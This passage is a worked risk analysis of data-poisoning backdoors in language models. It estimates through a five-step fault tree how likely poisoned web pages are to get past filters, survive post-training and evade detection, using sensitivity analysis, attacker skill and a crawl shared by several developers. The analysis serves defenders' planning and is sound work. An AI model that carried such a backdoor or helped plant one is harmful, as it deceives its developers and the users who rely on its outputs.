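| Attempt | Does anyone seriously try to poison the web data for this run? | 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.9 |
| Entry | Does enough poison get through the crawl and the filters? | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Learning | Does the model learn the backdoor? | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Survival | Does the backdoor still work after post-training? | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
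| Non-detection | Do the developer's checks miss it before release? | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.95 |

An attempt here means a whole campaign, so 200,000 automated comments count as one attempt. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the total is their product:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0252

The developer therefore has a 2.5% chance of releasing a model with a hidden backdoor, or about one run in 40. Fifty earlier runs without a known case wouldn't contradict this estimate. Even with perfect detection, they would rule out only probabilities above about 6%.

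Engineers who draw fault trees look for what Touzet and colleagues call minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. This network has only one, made up of all five steps, so a developer who completely blocks any one step closes the route. Including an insider who edits the data after filtering would add a second set. The example leaves that out, so the 2.5% is not the total chance of a backdoor.

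### How much each step matters

The total is 0.00075% when every step is at the bottom of its range and 58%, about 78,000 times as much, when every step is at the top. In the next table, one step varies at a time while the others stay at their central values.

| Step varied | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.08% | 7.6% | 90 |
| Entry | 0.50% | 4.5% | 9 |
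| Learning | 1.6% | 3.0% | 1.9 |
| Survival | 0.42% | 6.7% | 16 |
| Non-detection | 1.1% | 3.4% | 3.2 |

Experiments can best measure the learning and survival steps. Suppose they narrowed learning to between 0.8 and 0.9, and survival to between 0.2 and 0.4. The extremes would then be 0.005% and 28%, which still differ by a factor of about 5,800. The attempt step accounts for a factor of 90, more than all the other steps combined. Even if experiments measured learning and survival exactly, the extremes would differ by a factor of about 2,600.

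The experiments can still be useful. Murray and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis to find which uncertainty raises the upper end of the risk most. Here, lowering the top of the attempt range from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the upper end of the risk from 58% to 19%. Lowering the top of the survival range from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces it to 22%, which is nearly as good, and a developer can at least test survival.

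Risk analysts have had similar trouble with systems they understand much better. Abrahamsson's *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis* (2000) describes an exercise in which 11 European teams assessed the same ammonia storage facility between 1988 and 1990. Their risk estimates varied greatly, even though no one was trying to hide information from them.

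### From extremes to a distribution

The 58% requires all five steps to be at the top of their ranges at once. If each step independently had a 1 in 20 chance of being that high, the chance of all five being that high would be 1 in 3.2 million. The same applies to the bottom of the ranges. Combining several cautious assumptions can overstate a risk in this way. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) calls this "compounding conservatism" and cites research that found a dramatic effect in some cases and a smaller one in others.

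A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this, but the analyst must first decide how likely each value within a range is. The table gives approximate results for two choices, both treating the uncertainties about the five steps as independent.

| How values are spread within each range | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT distribution, with the central value most likely | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8% |
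| Log-uniform distribution | 0.013% | 0.21% | 0.77% | 3.5% |

A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so the attempt probability is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.03 as between 0.3 and 0.9. The distribution does not use the central values.

The middle 90% of results spans a factor of about 15 in the first row and 270 in the second, far less than 78,000. The medians still differ by a factor of 12, even though both rows use the same input ranges. Most of that gap comes from the attempt step, where the PERT distribution implies only about a 5% chance that the attempt probability is below 0.1 and the log-uniform distribution implies 51%. The PERT figure is a strong claim about potential attackers nobody has counted, and an analyst could easily make it by accident by choosing a software default.

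### Comparisons that don't need the attempt probability

Suppose a new filter halves the chance that enough poison gets in, from 0.5 to 0.25. The next table shows the effect for three attempt probabilities.

| Attempt probability | Total without the filter | Total with the filter | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.084% | 0.042% | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 2.52% | 1.26% | 1.26 |
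| 0.9 | 7.56% | 3.78% | 3.78 |

The filter halves the total in every row because the attempt probability multiplies the total both with and without the filter, so it cancels out of the ratio. A scanner that lowers the chance of missing a backdoor from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the total by only 29%, so at the same price the filter is the better purchase whatever the attempt probability.

But whether either is worth buying depends on the attempt probability, because the reduction in percentage points is 90 times as large in the last row as in the first. If a hidden backdoor would cost $100 million and the filter costs $500,000 per run, the filter pays for itself only when the attempt probability is above about 12%. The developer only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold, rather than estimate it exactly.

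The halving also assumes that attackers don't change route. If half of them switched to bought datasets, and that route worked as well as the web did before the filter, the total would fall by only a quarter.

### Attackers' skill as a common cause

A skilled attacker is more likely to get past the filter, plant a backdoor that lasts, and avoid detection. Suppose half of all serious attempts come from skilled attackers and half from unskilled ones.

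| Step | Skilled | Unskilled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Survival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Non-detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The averages match the central values, but the total is higher:

0.3 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.044

The risk rises from 2.5% to 4.4% because skilled attackers make 80% of the attempts that get through the filter. Among those attempts, the average chance of survival is 0.42 rather than 0.3. By the last step, the chance that the checks miss the backdoor is 0.88 rather than 0.7. The simple product would be right if an expert gave these higher values by assuming at each step that the earlier ones had succeeded. An expert who pictured an average attacker at each step would give 0.3 and 0.7, and underestimate the risk.

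For such cases, Murray and colleagues recommend adding a common parent, which in this example is a node for skill with arrows to the steps it affects. When the analyst knows that events tend to happen together but can't identify the cause, a copula can link them. A copula is a function that controls how often the events coincide without changing each event's own probability. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity.

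Attackers' skill also complicates the advice about the filter. Suppose the filter stops all the unskilled attackers but only lowers the skilled attackers' chance of entry from 0.8 to 0.5. The average chance of entry still falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25, but the total falls by only 39%, from 4.4% to 2.7%, because many of the attacks the filter now stops would probably have failed later anyway. A developer who tests a filter with crude planted documents could therefore overestimate its value.

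Other common causes affect the estimates themselves. If small models are a poor guide to frontier models, the values for learning and survival may both be wrong in the same direction. The attempt probability may also depend on the later steps, because people are more likely to try an attack they expect to work. SaferAI's models leave out this dependence, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Either kind of dependence would make extreme results more likely than they are in the simulated distributions.

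### One crawl, five developers

Supply-chain researchers pay special attention to components that many others rely on. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) examines how flaws in open-source packages spread to the packages built on them, and treats packages that connect several groups as possible single points of failure. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) studies how the effect of a compromised AI vendor depends on the banks it serves. A shared web crawl could be a similar point of failure for training data.

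Suppose five developers each train a model on the same filtered copy of a crawl. The attempt and entry steps then happen once for all five, with a combined probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The last three steps happen separately for each developer, with a combined probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Each developer still has a 2.5% chance of releasing a model with a backdoor. The table compares this case with one in which the five developers share no data.

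| Outcome | Separate data | Shared crawl |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model has a hidden backdoor | 12% | 9% |
| At least two do | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| All five do | 1 in 98 million | 1 in 50,000 |

Sharing a crawl slightly lowers the chance of at least one failure, because there is only one target to poison. But it makes two or more failures five times as likely, and failure of all five about 2,000 times as likely. Someone who multiplied the five 2.5% estimates would conclude that a simultaneous failure was practically impossible. Customers who keep a second supplier as a backup would get much less protection than they expect.

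If someone finds a web-poisoning backdoor in one of the five released models, the poison must have been in the shared copy, and the probability of such a backdoor in each of the other models rises from 2.5% to 16.8%. With separate data, it stays at 2.5%. The developers therefore have reason to warn one another, though each company usually filters a real crawl differently, which would weaken the link between the models.

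### Harm on a separate scale

So far the network gives only the probability of a hidden backdoor. Huang and colleagues keep likelihood and harm apart by using two graphs with the same structure, one for the chance that an attack succeeds and one for the chance of severe impact. For poisoning, an analyst could add a node for the size of the harm, with its own invented probabilities:

- $1 million in 70% of cases
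- $100 million in 25% of cases
- $10 billion in 5% of cases

The average harm from a hidden backdoor is then about $526 million, and the expected loss per training run is 0.0252 × $526 million, or about $13 million. The $10 billion case accounts for 95% of that expected loss. If its probability were 1% instead of 5%, with the difference added to the mildest case, the expected loss would fall to about $3 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, very large losses, and advise modelling such losses separately.

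### Six ways to report what is unknown

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered from 0 to 5. The table applies them to this example.

| Level | What the analyst reports | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | Poisoned web pages can reach a training run |
| 1 | The worst case | A loss of $10 billion, with no probability |
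| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A loss of $100 million, if $10 billion seems too unlikely to plan for |
| 3 | A best estimate | A 2.5% chance, or an expected loss of $13 million |
| 4 | One risk curve | The chance of losing at least each amount, with all uncertainty combined |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | A separate curve for each plausible set of assumptions |

Levels 4 and 5 differ in how they treat randomness and ignorance. Abrahamsson illustrates the difference with Hofer's example of two dice, one that someone keeps throwing and one that lies covered on a table. Every number has a 1 in 6 chance on either die, but lifting the cover reveals the number on the second. Whether a moderator happens to delete a planted comment is more like the thrown die, while whether a group is already planning to poison the next crawl is more like the covered one, since somebody knows the answer.

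A level 5 report can show this ignorance directly. Each row below gives three points on one risk curve.

| Attempt probability | Loss of at least $1 million | At least $100 million | At least $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 0.76% | 0.13% |
| 0.9 | 7.6% | 2.3% | 0.38% |

A level 4 report would merge the three rows. If the analyst thought them equally likely, the report would give a 1.0% chance of losing at least $100 million, which hides the 90-fold spread between the rows.

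More detail isn't always worth the effort. Paté-Cornell points out that a thorough treatment can be complex and costly, and in Abrahamsson's summary, level 0 is enough when a precaution is cheap and the decision is clear. A developer who can strip comment sections from crawled pages at little cost doesn't need a network to justify it. Deciding whether to delay a release for months is much harder, and a family of curves might be worth producing for that decision. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels in high-stakes decisions about AI, but warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

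### Everything in one score

A security team may still want a single number from 0 to 10. It can get one by taking the base-10 logarithm of the expected loss in dollars, so that $1 million scores 6 and $10 million scores 7. The poisoned web pages, with an expected loss of about $13 million, score 7.1.

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Central values | 7.1 |
| Central values, with the filter that halves entry | 6.8 |
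| Attempt probability of 0.01 | 5.6 |
| Attempt probability of 0.9 | 7.6 |
| All five steps at the low end | 3.6 |
| All five steps at the high end | 8.5 |
| A fault that affects half of all runs and costs $26.5 million | 7.1 |

The fault in the last row scores the same as the backdoor, but a company would handle the two differently. It could budget for a fault that occurs every second run, whereas the backdoor will probably cost nothing for years and might then cost $10 billion. The most dependable result is that the filter halves the risk, but this changes the score by only 0.3, which looks trivial. And if all five developers who share a crawl publish a 7.1, their customers can't tell from the scores that the models may fail together.

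The score also contains decisions that its readers don't see, such as how to weigh rare disasters against frequent nuisances. The Institute of Medicine reports a similar objection to the safety factors that environmental regulators use, because they contain judgements by analysts who don't make the final decision. A ranked list of scores, like the one Shapira and colleagues produce, is safer to use if the system's owner can still see the answers behind each score.

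Someone who has only the score of 7.1 can't revise it either. If new experiments lowered the survival probability from 0.3 to 0.1, they would have to ask the analyst for a new score, whereas anyone with the five probabilities could work out that the total had fallen from 2.5% to 0.84%.
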